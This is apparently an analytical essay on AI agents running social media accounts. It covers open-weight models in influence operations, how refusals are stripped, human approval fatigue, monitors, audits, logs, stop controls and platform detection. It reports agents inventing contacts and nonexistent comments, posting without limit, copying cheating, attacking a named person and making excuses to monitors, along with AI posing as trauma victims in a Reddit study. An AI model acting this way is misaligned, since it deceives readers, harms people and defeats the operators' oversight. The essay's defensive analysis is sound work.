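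If those lags still hold, an operator in December 2026 can rent an open-weight model about as capable as the best closed models of August 2026, or run one on a home computer that roughly matches the best of December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, whose blog found a small audience in AI Village, was among the leading models at that time.

The lag hardly matters for writing. Recorded Future (2025) found that CopyCop was probably generating its articles with two uncensored versions of Llama-3-8b, a small model that was already more than a year old. The network could presumably have used something better, but most readers of a fake local news site will only glance at the headline, which a small model can write.

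Running an account for months is harder, and benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones at it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores. An agent that makes 191 model calls a day has many chances to go wrong, so a slightly less reliable model could need much more attention. Yet *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges the open-weight GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same agentic tasks as closed models.

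The lag in open-weight models probably doesn't delay covert operators in writing posts, but it probably delays them by between four months and a year in running accounts with little help. Even that may overstate the effect. Most of the operators in Anthropic's cases reached hardly anyone even with Claude, and a better model doesn't provide an outlet such as a radio station.

The lag gives defenders some warning. If operators try a new tactic on closed models first, the providers of those models can describe it before open-weight models are good enough to copy it. But the detection times in Anthropic's report suggest that a four-month lag could easily end before anyone describes the tactic.

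### Which remedies suit persuasive writing

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists four conditions for running an influence operation with a language model. Somebody must have built a model, the propagandist must have access to it and a way to spread its output, and the output must affect its audience. The main proposals for open-weight models deal with the first two conditions, building and access.

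A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals doesn't unlock it. This could work for specialist knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen, because most users will never need it. But persuasive writing is everywhere, including in advertisements, sermons, charity appeals, and letters to the editor. A model that had learned from none of it couldn't write a museum's social media posts. A filter also couldn't pick out the dishonest examples, since a comment attributed to an invented mother may match a real mother's word for word.

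Developers can also try to make refusals harder to remove, but progress so far is uneven. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer releases from several model families and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder. Young also cites a test in which 79–98% of attacks succeeded against models with tamper protection, compared with 99% against a model without it.

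Even perfect tamper resistance would only preserve the refusals a model was released with, and GLM 5.2 was released with very few for this purpose. A developer would first have to train the model to refuse much more political writing, which would make it less useful to honest users. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the most propaganda in the test by Quelle and colleagues, but it also failed to write a straightforward post for 30% of the harmless claims, often because it added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics.

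**Staged release.** A developer can offer a model as a service before publishing the weights, and hold the weights back if people misuse it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and released the weights on July 27. Eleven days is too short to spot the kind of campaign that took Anthropic months to find. The Combating Terrorism Center article proposes that developers try to strip the safeguards from their own models before release, publish the results, and restrict or cancel the release if a highly capable model fails. According to the article, no major open-weight release is known to have published such a test.

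Withholding a model's weights is a sensible precaution if the model could help someone build a weapon. It comes too late to prevent propaganda, because people already have models on their computers that write well enough, and CopyCop could keep using the one it has.

The article also calls for the companies that store and run open-weight models to take some responsibility. A website such as Hugging Face could remove models stripped of their safeguards, which would inconvenience casual users but not anyone who already had a copy. Companies that rent out models could do more, because they have paying customers and could check on those who run stripped models at scale, much as Anthropic checks on users of Claude.

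This is the most promising of the four, because it restores monitoring for the large models that are best at running accounts, but it would miss operators who use small ones. The museum's agent processes about 2 million tokens a day, so a thousand similar agents would process 2 billion, or about 23,000 a second. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, so the thousand agents would need about 370 trillion a second, which one or two high-end data-center chips can provide. A model that small would be an unreliable agent, but it might be good enough for a campaign that only needed comments, and a company renting out the chips would have little reason to investigate such a small order.

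None of this changes the other two needs on the list, spreading the output and affecting an audience. A propagandist whose model produces whatever is requested still has to obtain accounts and find readers, and social media platforms can make both difficult whichever model wrote the posts.

### The case for open weights

Publishing weights has large benefits, which the Combating Terrorism Center article acknowledges even as it warns about models stripped of their safeguards. Organisations choose open-weight models for cost, privacy and control of their own systems. A charity that works with refugees may not want to send their messages to a company abroad. If it runs its own copy of a model, nobody else can read those messages, for the same reason that nobody else can read the baby food company's persona files.

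Independent research depends on open weights too. El and Zou had to retrain models to learn how an audience affects the models' honesty, and Orlando's simulated campaign ran on Llama 3.3. Researchers can repeat such experiments on the same model years later, whereas a provider may change or withdraw a closed one. Young's study of how well refusals hold up would have been impossible without the weights.

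Competition keeps prices down and stops a few companies from deciding what everyone's software will write. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for instance, wrote posts for 96% of the harmless claims that Quelle and colleagues gave it, but for only 18% of the factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Someone with the weights can try to train the model to write such posts. The same freedom lets people remove both censorship and a model's refusal to help with propaganda, and a technical measure is unlikely to allow one and prevent the other. Likewise, Anthropic's block on Iran applies to dissidents as well as propagandists, and dissidents have more to fear from a service that can identify them.

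Open-weight models can also help defenders. A newsroom can sort through thousands of suspicious posts on its own computers, and a researcher can generate realistic propaganda to test a detector, which is difficult with a model that keeps refusing. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia also see an opportunity for Western governments to run offensive information campaigns. That is harder to count as a benefit, since the people targeted would presumably consider those campaigns influence operations.

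The case for restricting open weights to prevent influence operations is weak. Restrictions would burden charities and researchers, while propagandists could keep using the models they already have. The case is stronger for models that could help with weapons, because refusals block more there and the knowledge people lack is harder to find elsewhere.

An honest operator who chooses an open-weight model takes on some of the provider's work. If a museum runs one privately and its agent starts inventing admirers overnight, no outside company will have the prompts. The museum will find out from its own logs, if it keeps any, or from a complaint.

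## How an operator can oversee the agent

Checking the museum's 35 posts and replies takes about half an hour a day. If a retailer gives each of its 100 branches a labelled account, and each account's agent takes 20 actions a day, there are 2,000 actions to check daily. At 30 seconds each, checking them takes 16.7 hours a day, or 117 hours a week, which is full-time work for about three people. At $20 an hour, this costs $333 a day, about three times as much as running the 100 agents on an open-weight model at the prices assumed earlier.

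A single reviewer who spent five seconds on each action could finish in under three hours. The records would still show that a person had approved every post, just as they would after a careful review.

### What happens to a reviewer's attention

Programmers have tried this kind of review on a large scale. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" without really reading the request.

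Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, and a test with dangerous commands is better evidence. The developer site Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automated check stopped 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

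At 30 seconds per action, the retailer's reviewer would reach 50 prompts in 25 minutes. If 1% of the day's 2,000 actions break the retailer's rules, that is 20 violations. A reviewer who catches 5% of them stops one and approves the other 19.

The figure for social media may well be better, because most people find an insult easier to spot than a dangerous line of code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells the product with the automated check. But there is no obvious reason reading posts for hours would be less tiring than reading commands.

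A reliable agent can make the problem worse. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially if it has worked well before. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. But a low rejection rate could mean either that the reviewer is missing bad posts or that nearly all the posts are fine. The retailer could find out which by planting some bad posts in the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops.

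Claude Code's users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. People may also reject a plan because they would prefer another one, but a branch manager should probably still spend more time on next week's plan than on each of the 140 actions that follow from it.

### Approval by risk level

The retailer could instead require approval only for actions that might do real harm. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, did this for its IT helpdesk agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an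 engineer to approve the fix. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

This system is harder to apply to social media because Dayos lets its agent act alone only where staff can reverse a mistake. IMDA lists "sending communications" as an example of an irreversible action, along with permanently deleting data and making payments. Under a strict reading, a person would have to approve every post, which would again take the retailer 16.7 hours a day.

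A sensible operator would therefore grade posts by the harm they could do. An answer about opening hours is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a reply to a complaint, a claim about a named person or a first message to a stranger might. If 5% of the 2,000 actions are in the riskier group, a reviewer can spend two minutes on each and finish in 3.3 hours. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly lets an agent run unattended on his own code but checks each item himself when it reviews other teams' work for him.

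The agent shouldn't decide which posts need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, leaves that decision to the system's designers or operators. The retailer could use a fixed rule that sends any post containing a person's name, a price or a health claim to a reviewer. The rule would still miss some harmful posts, such as a sarcastic reply that names nobody.

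### Limits and fixed lists

Posting limits work well against an agent that won't stop posting. A cap of 30 comments a day would have stopped Claude Opus long before it reached 187,270 comments. A limit also determines how much damage an agent can do between checks. If an account can post 20 times a day and someone looks at it every Monday, it can publish 140 bad posts before anyone notices. Spending limits work the same way for model costs and advertising.

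A posting limit doesn't prevent a single terrible post, and MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh with just one. The retailer also needs a limit for the whole campaign, because a hundred accounts can each stay within their own limits and still flood a small town's forum.

An operator can set a fixed list of the tools, accounts and perhaps conversations the agent can use, and the software refuses everything else. An agent that can only publish from one account can't post praise from fake ones. This protection largely disappears if the list includes a web browser, because the agent could then open another account. Where the platform offers separate tools for posting and replying, the operator should therefore list those instead of a browser.

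Software should enforce both kinds of control. IMDA's case study on OpenClaw warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions. On social media, it would be wise to also stop the agent from changing its persona file and heartbeat checklist, which it can otherwise rewrite.

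Even a perfect list of permitted tools doesn't restrict what a post says. The agent can publish a false claim about a competitor with the same tool it uses to publish a business's opening hours.

### A second model as monitor

A second model can read every post before publication and hold back the ones that seem to break the rules. If it caught 89% of violations, as Anthropic's check did with dangerous commands, it would stop about 18 of the retailer's 20 daily violations. If it also wrongly held 2% of the 1,980 acceptable actions, or about 40, a person would have 58 items to read, which would take half an hour. Nearly a third would be real violations, so the reviewer would have a reason to keep paying attention.

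The 89% for commands may not hold for posts. A monitor can recognise an insult from the text alone, but it needs the sales figures to check whether a branch sold 400 coats last week. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company that automates security questionnaires, deals with this by having a model check each answer against the documents the agent retrieved. According to IMDA, the system ends the attempt if the answer still fails after three rounds.

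A monitor can also accept the agent's excuses, as Anthropic's probably would have in one of the company's incidents. A retailer's monitor should therefore judge the post and the evidence separately from the agent's argument for publishing it. Using a different company's model for the monitor might also help, since two copies of the same model are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

### Sampled audits

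The retailer can also let low-risk posts go out and check some of them afterwards. If 1% of actions break the rules, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one violation is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Reading 300 actions takes two and a half hours. Drawn from a week's 14,000 actions, such a sample replaces 117 hours of reading. The size of the campaign hardly matters, but the frequency of violations matters a great deal:

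| Actions that break the rules | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. The 95% falls to 78% if the auditor recognises only half of them, and to 34% if the auditor does as badly as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. A rested auditor who reads the 300 posts over a week will probably do better than one who reads them all in one afternoon.

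An audit that finds no violations can also miss many bad posts. Finding none in 300 actions is good evidence that fewer than about 1% break the rules, but 1% would still mean 20 bad posts a day. Audits therefore suit common, minor faults, such as exaggerated discounts, but the retailer needs a control that works before publication for rare and serious ones, such as threats.

The operator should read the week's most popular posts as well as the random sample. Popular posts reach the most people, and if misleading posts attract more attention, a larger share of the popular posts will be misleading.

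### Logs and a stop control

Without logs, nobody can establish what the agent did or who told it to do it, although logs don't prevent any of its actions. A complete log for a social media agent would include the operator's messages, every version of the persona and memory files, each tool call, and the platform's own confirmation that a post appeared. The confirmation matters because DeepSeek-V3.2 reported seven comments that never existed. The model's written reasoning is also worth keeping, although IMDA cautions that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

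The agent must not be able to edit the log. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a record until a person has reviewed it. It also notes that agents' logs are huge and repetitive, which makes the useful parts hard to find. Operators can't yet rely on a settled format. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) summarizes comments that companies and research groups sent to the US government, and reports that several of them consider logging standards underdeveloped.

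A stop control has to work even on an agent that doesn't respond to requests, such as Kimi K3. It should cancel the agent's permission to post, turn off its timer, and clear the queue of scheduled posts. Operators can easily forget the queue. If the Bangladeshi fake news operator had switched off only the program that wrote the stories, scheduled videos could have kept appearing for a month.

The retailer should test the control before needing it, and time how long the posts take to stop. Its accounts take about 83 actions an hour, so each hour spent looking for the right password allows about 83 more. The retailer also needs someone who is willing to use the control. MJ Rathbun's operator could presumably have switched the agent off at any time during the six days after the attack.

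### Harms that no single post shows

If a customer complains online about cold soup at one of the retailer's cafés, each of the 100 branch accounts might reply, "Sorry to hear this." A reviewer could reasonably approve any one of those replies, but receiving all 100 would feel like mockery or an attack.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote twelve near-identical messages to game developers, and AI Village staff approved each one individually. Dividing reviews among several people makes such repetition harder to notice. If three reviewers had split those messages at random, each would have seen about four.

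Dishonest marketing can be invisible in the same way. According to Anthropic, the operator behind the Kenyan political tweets also turned a shop's promotional message into tweets that seemed to come from ordinary people, with a link in every fifth one. Someone who read a single tweet would see a shopper recommending a shop, and could notice the pattern of links only by reading the tweets together.

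Reviewers need to see the campaign as a whole, with posts grouped by recipient, topic and time. Simple software can count how many accounts have answered the same person today, or how many posts share most of their wording. Deciding whether a pattern is acceptable still takes judgement, since customers would want a hundred branches to announce the same product recall.

### Approved and still dishonest

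Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Can AI Change Your View*, the researchers' own summary, describes a system that wrote 16 drafts of each reply and used a model to choose one through a knockout tournament. Semi-automated accounts then posted the chosen draft. For some replies, another model first read up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

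The people who had started the discussions said that 17% of the generic replies and 18% of the personalised ones changed their view, compared with 3% of human comments. These figures cover 478 of the 1,061 discussions, because the researchers excluded those that were later deleted. Some of the accounts had also invented relevant life stories, so the figures don't measure how persuasive the arguments were by themselves.

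According to *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), a researcher reviewed every comment to make sure nothing harmful or unethical was posted. The team told the forum's moderators much the same. Neither statement gives the number of comments the reviewers rejected. The summary's diagram of the system doesn't include the review, so it is unclear whether reviewers could edit a comment or only block it.

If the reviewers did read everything, they still let through comments in which the AI posed as a male victim of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists these and others. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers admitted knowingly breaking this rule.

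Fatigue is a poor explanation for why reviewers let the false identities through. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments in about four months. That is about 15 a day, or less than eight minutes of review at 30 seconds each. The reviewers were checking whether a comment would cause harm, and apparently they judged that a false identity would not. Reading the comments more carefully could not have fixed the deception, because the researchers had designed it into the study, believing that disclosing the AI would have made the research impossible.

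The moderators also report that the team switched from the values-based arguments in its approved plan to personalised ones without first consulting the university's ethics commission. A company can easily depart from its approved plan in the same way if it approves a campaign in January and adjusts it every week. The university formally warned the lead researcher. The team later decided not to publish the results, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

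The network that impersonated an Iranian activist, which Anthropic labels GTG-84006, had an approval committee and more layers of review than most legitimate companies. Yet early posts on its Instagram accounts deliberately left out the name of the Mojahedin, the group behind them. The network also made AI-generated presenters look like ordinary Iranians and hid that they were artificial. Anthropic doesn't describe what the committee checked for. If it checked that everyone followed the plan, a stricter committee would only have made the deception more consistent.

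An operator who wants approval to keep a campaign honest has to ask reviewers whether every statement in a post is true, whether readers would object if they knew who was behind the account, and whether the post is allowed where it will appear. The Zurich comments would have failed all three checks.

### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to publish advice for operators of agents, although most of it is about business software and cyber security.

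| Guidance | Actions that need a person's approval | Who decides where approval applies |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA, Singapore, May 2026 | High-stakes or irreversible actions, including sending communications; unusual behavior | The organisation, though users can add their own limits |
| Six cyber security agencies, May 2026 | High-impact actions and those where mistakes are costly | Designers or operators, and never the agent |
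| NIST, United States, February 2026 | None specified | Not specified |

IMDA gives the most detail about the people who approve an agent's actions. It says they should understand the subject, receive short and clear requests, and have their own performance audited. It also recommends refusing an action by default if the supervisor is unreachable, which would keep an agent from posting without approval over a long weekend.

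The six agencies are more cautious about agents in general, and advise using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions of moderate risk, and they reserve human approval for the highest risks. Relying on agents for approval seems unwise for a social media campaign, because every other agent in AI Village treated o3's invented list of 93 contacts as real, and the agents in Vaid's experiments copied one another's cheating.

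In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, promises voluntary guidelines and research into how agents prove their identity. The initiative set no rule about who must approve what when it was announced. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the work could still influence how companies vet their suppliers and what regulators expect of companies. According to the Technology Policy Institute, several companies that sent comments to NIST favor human approval for consequential actions. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint.

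Marketing software companies give similar advice. In *What is a social media AI agent*, a Hootsuite article, Rodrigue (2026) tells marketers to decide what the agent can do alone, what needs approval and what only people should do. None of this guidance covers how to sort a day's posts and replies into those groups, so operators have to work it out themselves.

### A complete design for one charity

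Imagine a charity that repairs old bicycles and gives them to people who can't afford one. It has a labelled automated account, and its director has told the agent to "grow our following". A target like this can reward the wrong behavior, so the director replaces it:

*Until March 31, help people in the town donate a bicycle, apply for one or volunteer in the workshop. Do this by posting accurate information and answering questions. If there is nothing useful to post, post nothing.*

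Staff ask each donor, applicant and volunteer how they heard about the charity, and give the agent the totals once a month. It doesn't see view counts. The agent will learn slowly, because a rise from six bicycles to nine could easily be chance. The communications officer can still look at the view counts and suggest topics.

The director then lists the forbidden means and, for each, something that enforces the ban:

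| The agent must not | What enforces this |
|---|---|
| Create or use other accounts | It can post from only one account and has no browser |
| Buy followers or advertising | It has no way to pay |
| Contact people who haven't written first | Its reply tool works only under the charity's own posts |
| Invent facts, figures or quotations | A monitor compares each post with a file of approved facts |
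| Pose as a donor, a recipient or a member of staff | The account's label, the instructions and the monitor |
| Tell a recipient's story without written consent | The officer checks for the consent form |
| Write many drafts and pick the most engaging | The software accepts only one draft, plus corrections |

Next come the approval levels, for an expected 20 actions a day:

| Who decides | Actions | Number a day |
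|---|---|---|
| The agent, if the monitor doesn't object | Replies that answer a question from the fact file | 15 |
| The communications officer | Original posts; replies to complaints, journalists or people in distress; anything outside the fact file | 5 |
| Staff only, without the agent | Private messages; advertising; changes to the goal, persona file or fact file | As needed |

The software allows at most 2 original posts and 30 replies a day, 3 replies to any one person, and $10 a day in model costs.

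The officer's five daily approvals take two minutes each, or 10 minutes in total. On Fridays, a trustee who takes no part in the approvals reads all 105 of the week's automatic replies, sorted by recipient so that repetition is easy to see. This takes 53 minutes at 30 seconds per reply. Once a month, the trustee slips five bad posts into the officer's queue to see whether the officer stops them.

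The whole arrangement takes about two hours a week, the same as approving everything in advance at the same reading speeds, but someone who asks at nine in the evening where to leave a bicycle gets an answer immediately. The charity should approve everything in advance for the first month, in line with the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to increase an agent's independence gradually, and should continue to do so if it doesn't mind slow replies. Sampling would start to save time if ten such charities shared the system. Reading all of their automatic replies would take almost nine hours a week, compared with two and a half for a sample of 300.

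The software stops the agent automatically if it reaches a limit, if the log stops recording, or if the officer hasn't opened the approval queue for 48 hours. The officer or the trustee must stop the agent if it publishes a false statement about a person, contacts anyone by a route that isn't on the list, or repeats a mistake after a correction. Either can cancel the agent's permission to post, turn off the timer and clear the queue. They practise this once a month and then watch the account for an hour, long enough for two heartbeats, to make sure nothing appears.

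Anyone who restarts the agent first writes down what went wrong and what they have changed. Even if nothing goes wrong, the agent stops on March 31 unless the charity's director renews it, so it won't keep running if everyone forgets about it.

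## What platforms and the law can do from outside

The bicycle charity's controls work because its staff want them to. The baby food company that invents two hundred mothers would install no such controls, and a careless operator might install them all and then stop checking the approval queue. In both cases, a platform can find and remove the accounts, and a court or regulator can make the operator pay for the harm. At first, none of them has the operator's instructions, so they have to infer what the operator did from the accounts' activity.

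### How platforms find accounts that work together

Investigators learn more from how accounts behave, what technical traces they leave and how they connect to one another than from individual comments. A platform would learn little by reading the invented mothers' comments one at a time.

Behavior can expose an account even when it has posted nothing suspicious and there is almost no text for a program to check. Meta describes a Russian network that created Facebook Pages in advance, some by months, and renamed them all at once just before a campaign aimed at Hungary's election. Meta also acted against about 575,000 mostly inactive accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be stored until they looked old enough to use.

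Technical traces include the devices, network addresses and phone numbers behind an account. If two hundred accounts that claim to belong to mothers all log in from one office, they are probably not run by two hundred different mothers. Operators can hide some of these traces. The Iranian meme network, for example, used only connections that appeared to be in the US or Canada.

AI-written text can contain traces of its origin. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) searches the text of an AI-driven campaign for repeated passages and leaked prompt instructions. It also tries to identify the model with RAIDAR, a method that has a model rewrite a text and measures how much the model changes. Models tend to make fewer changes to text written by a model.

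To study network structure, investigators compare accounts in pairs. Suppose two accounts each shared ten posts last week, and eight were the same. Cosine similarity, a common measure, divides the number of posts in common by the square root of the two totals multiplied together, which gives 8/√(10 × 10), or 0.8. Two accounts with no posts in common score 0. In the UK election data that Di Marco and colleagues used, accounts count as coordinated if they are connected by a similarity score in the top 1%.

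A high score shows that accounts act alike, but not why. Fans of a football club share the same posts without anyone organising them. Di Marco and colleagues call the UK accounts coordinated but don't call them inauthentic, because their data couldn't establish whether the accounts were genuine. A cut-off like the top 1% will also flag some accounts every week, even when nobody is running a campaign.

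### Does this still work against AI?

Meta reported in August 2026 that every influence network it had disrupted and described used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. It had still found them through behavior, technical indicators and network analysis, which it calls "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI".

That is good evidence that fluent AI writing doesn't make a network undetectable, but much weaker evidence that Meta catches most networks, since Meta can list only the ones it found. Meta found the fake Burke Institute think tank after reviewing information from OpenAI, which could see part of the operation that Meta couldn't.

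Journalists have themselves found plenty of manipulation on Meta's platforms. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) covers at least 17.5 million comments posted over twelve months on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of nine European public news outlets. The investigation found systematic manipulation, including political campaigns, hate speech from bots and commercial spam. Iran attracted more of the coordinated activity than any other topic. The 17.5 million comments include both real and fake ones, so the figure doesn't measure how common the fakes were. Outsiders also can't see which devices the accounts used, and may mistake some enthusiastic real people for a network. Still, the investigation suggests that Meta misses a good deal of manipulation.

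Whether AI agents will make campaigns harder to detect depends on why campaigns are detectable now. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* studied astroturfing, meaning fake grassroots campaigns, on several continents and found very similar patterns everywhere. One explanation is that hired staff don't care about the cause, so they put little effort into making their accounts distinct. That limit won't apply to AI agents, which can create two hundred distinct personas almost as easily as one.

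The study's other explanation, that any campaign has to coordinate its messages, should still apply. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, agents mostly re-shared their teammates' posts even when they didn't know who their teammates were. Agents will therefore probably be able to hide copied wording and synchronized posting well before they can hide that they are all promoting the same thing.

Meta describes its window of advantage as "real, but likely not indefinite". Removal also tends to move a campaign rather than end it. The Russian operation Doppelganger, which Meta has tracked since 2022, went silent in late January 2026 and came back in March with a new target, Hungary. It now runs alongside several smaller campaigns by the same organisations.

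### Finding small campaigns in a stream of posts

Programs that detect whether a single post is AI-written make many mistakes. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026, PLOS ONE) tested whether combining their results makes them more useful. Grimme used GPT to write artificial messages and mixed them into streams of real posts, so that the right answers were known. Of the several detectors tested, one built on RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, was best at picking out the artificial messages. The method then adds up the detector's results by time, user and topic to look for what Grimme calls micro-campaigns.

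A made-up example shows why it helps to count a detector's flags across many posts. Suppose the detector flags 70% of AI-written posts and 5% of human ones, and people write 1,000 posts on a topic in an hour. If a campaign adds 100 AI-written posts, the detector flags about 120 of the 1,100. If people had written all 1,100, it would flag about 55, give or take 7, so the excess is unmistakable. But people wrote about 50 of the 120 flagged posts, and the detector can't separate them from the AI-written ones.

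A campaign of 10 posts would raise the number of flags from about 50 to 57, which could easily be chance. *Lost in Transformation*, an earlier paper from the University of Münster, where Grimme works, similarly concluded that unreliable classifiers could still reveal campaigns if the campaigns released a lot of artificial content at the same time.

Grimme's method recovered clear patterns from the synthetic campaigns. When applied to posts about the 2024 US presidential election, it detected a rise in AI-written material and signs that users were coordinating at particular times and on new topics. The first result is more reliable because Grimme had planted the campaigns, whereas nobody knows which election posts were AI-written. Some of the rise could also come from ordinary people asking a chatbot to polish their opinions. A platform can use the method to decide where to investigate, but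 the results don't establish who should lose an account.

### Why automatic bans hit the wrong people

Suppose agents run 10,000 of a platform's one million accounts and people run the rest. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 2% of the people would flag 9,500 agents and 19,800 people. Agents would run only about a third of the flagged accounts.

The detector hasn't malfunctioned. People outnumber agents by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among people produces more flags than a high success rate among agents. The result depends heavily on how common agents are:

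| Accounts run by agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |

If the platform in the middle row banned every flagged account, two people would lose their accounts for each agent it removed. To make 95% of the bans correct without missing more agents, it would need to cut its false alarm rate from 2% to 0.05%. Staff could check the flagged accounts instead, but at five minutes each this would take 61 people a full working week, and they would presumably tire as other reviewers do.

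A better use of the detector is to decide which accounts to ask for more evidence. Suppose the platform asks all 29,300 accounts to confirm that a person is present, and 95% of the people pass but only 10% of the agents do. It would remove 8,550 agents and 990 people. About nine in ten removals would be correct, but 990 people is still a lot, and they would need a way to appeal. Meanwhile, the platform could slow a suspicious account's posting, which is easy to reverse.

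Even a correct flag may not justify a ban. A perfect detector would flag the museum's labelled account because an agent runs it, but the account has broken no rule. Bans make more sense when several kinds of evidence, such as shared devices, simultaneous renaming and invented identities, point to a deceptive network.

Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, according to *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (Help Net Security, 2026). At that scale, even a 1% error rate would mean 1,000 people wrongly losing their accounts every day. Reddit's updated AI systems also stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026).

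### Labels, identifiers and proof of personhood

Platforms could avoid some of this guesswork by making accounts declare what they are, or prove it.

**Labels** are the simplest option. Reddit marks permitted automated accounts with "[App]", and the label has appeared on account profiles since March 31, 2026. Social Media Today quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman: "If you see that label, you know you're interacting with a machine". But an account without the label may belong to a person or be an automated account whose operator left it off, and readers may trust it more because other accounts have one. Honest operators can add a label with almost no effort and without revealing who they are, but the baby food company would have to disclose its own automated accounts.

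**An agent identifier** links an agent to a person responsible for it. X already requires a basic version, in which an automated account must name its operator and link to an account that a human manages. A stronger version could work like a car's number plate. The public would see a code, a registrar would know the operator's name, and a court could order the registrar to reveal it. With such a system, Scott Shambaugh could have had somebody to contact on the day MJ Rathbun attacked him.

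The registrar's list would endanger some of the people on it if a government demanded it or hackers stole it. An exile who runs an agent to publish news of arrests at home therefore has good reason not to register. A hostile operator wouldn't register either, and would present the agent as a person. So identifiers work best for careless operators who mean no harm and aren't trying to hide.

With **proof of personhood**, platforms ask people to show that they are human. An issuer checks once that someone is a real and distinct person, perhaps with an identity document or an eye scan, and gives them a digital credential. Cryptography can let them prove to a platform that they hold the credential without revealing their name, and can stop them from using it to open a second account there.

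If platforms allowed each person only one account, the baby food company would need credentials from two hundred people. If it could rent them for $20 each, that would cost $4,000, about as much as running the agents for 18 days at the earlier prices. This would deter a casual spammer but probably not a government. The credential also shows only that a person opened the account, and that person can later hand the account to an agent.

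Limiting each person to one account hurts people who need two. A teacher might discuss work under her own name and an illness under another. Allowing five accounts per person would solve her problem, but it would also let a company run 200 accounts with only 40 people. Any check would also exclude some users, because they lack the right phone or document or don't want their eyes scanned. Reddit has about 130 million daily users, so if 2% of them couldn't pass a compulsory check, it would shut out 2.6 million people.

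| Measure | What it establishes | Effect on anonymity | Who it may exclude | How a hostile operator avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Software runs the account | Very little | Hardly anyone | Leaves it off |
| Agent identifier | Who answers for the agent | The registrar knows the operator | Operators for whom registration is dangerous | Presents the agent as a person |
| Proof of personhood | A person obtained the account | Depends on the design and the issuer | People without the right device or document | Pays people for their credentials |

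Reddit's approach seems about right. Help Net Security reports that Reddit plans to verify that users are human without making them disclose their real-world identity, and Biometric Update reports that it is still weighing the methods. If Reddit checks only accounts that look suspicious, most people will never face a check, and an innocent user who is flagged will lose a few minutes instead of an account. Reddit would still need detection to decide which accounts to ask for proof of personhood.

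### What the platforms' rules say now

| Platform | The rule that matters most to an agent's operator | How it enforces its rules |
|---|---|---|
| X | Automated accounts need a label and a named operator; AI-written replies need prior written approval | Limits on its programming interface, filtering from search, suspension |
| Meta | No coordinated networks that mislead people with false identities | Investigates whole networks and removes those that return |
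| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated material needs a label, and a label doesn't excuse harmful material | Mostly automated removal, with human moderators |
| Reddit | Permitted automated accounts carry the [App] label | Mass removal of accounts; checks on suspected bots |

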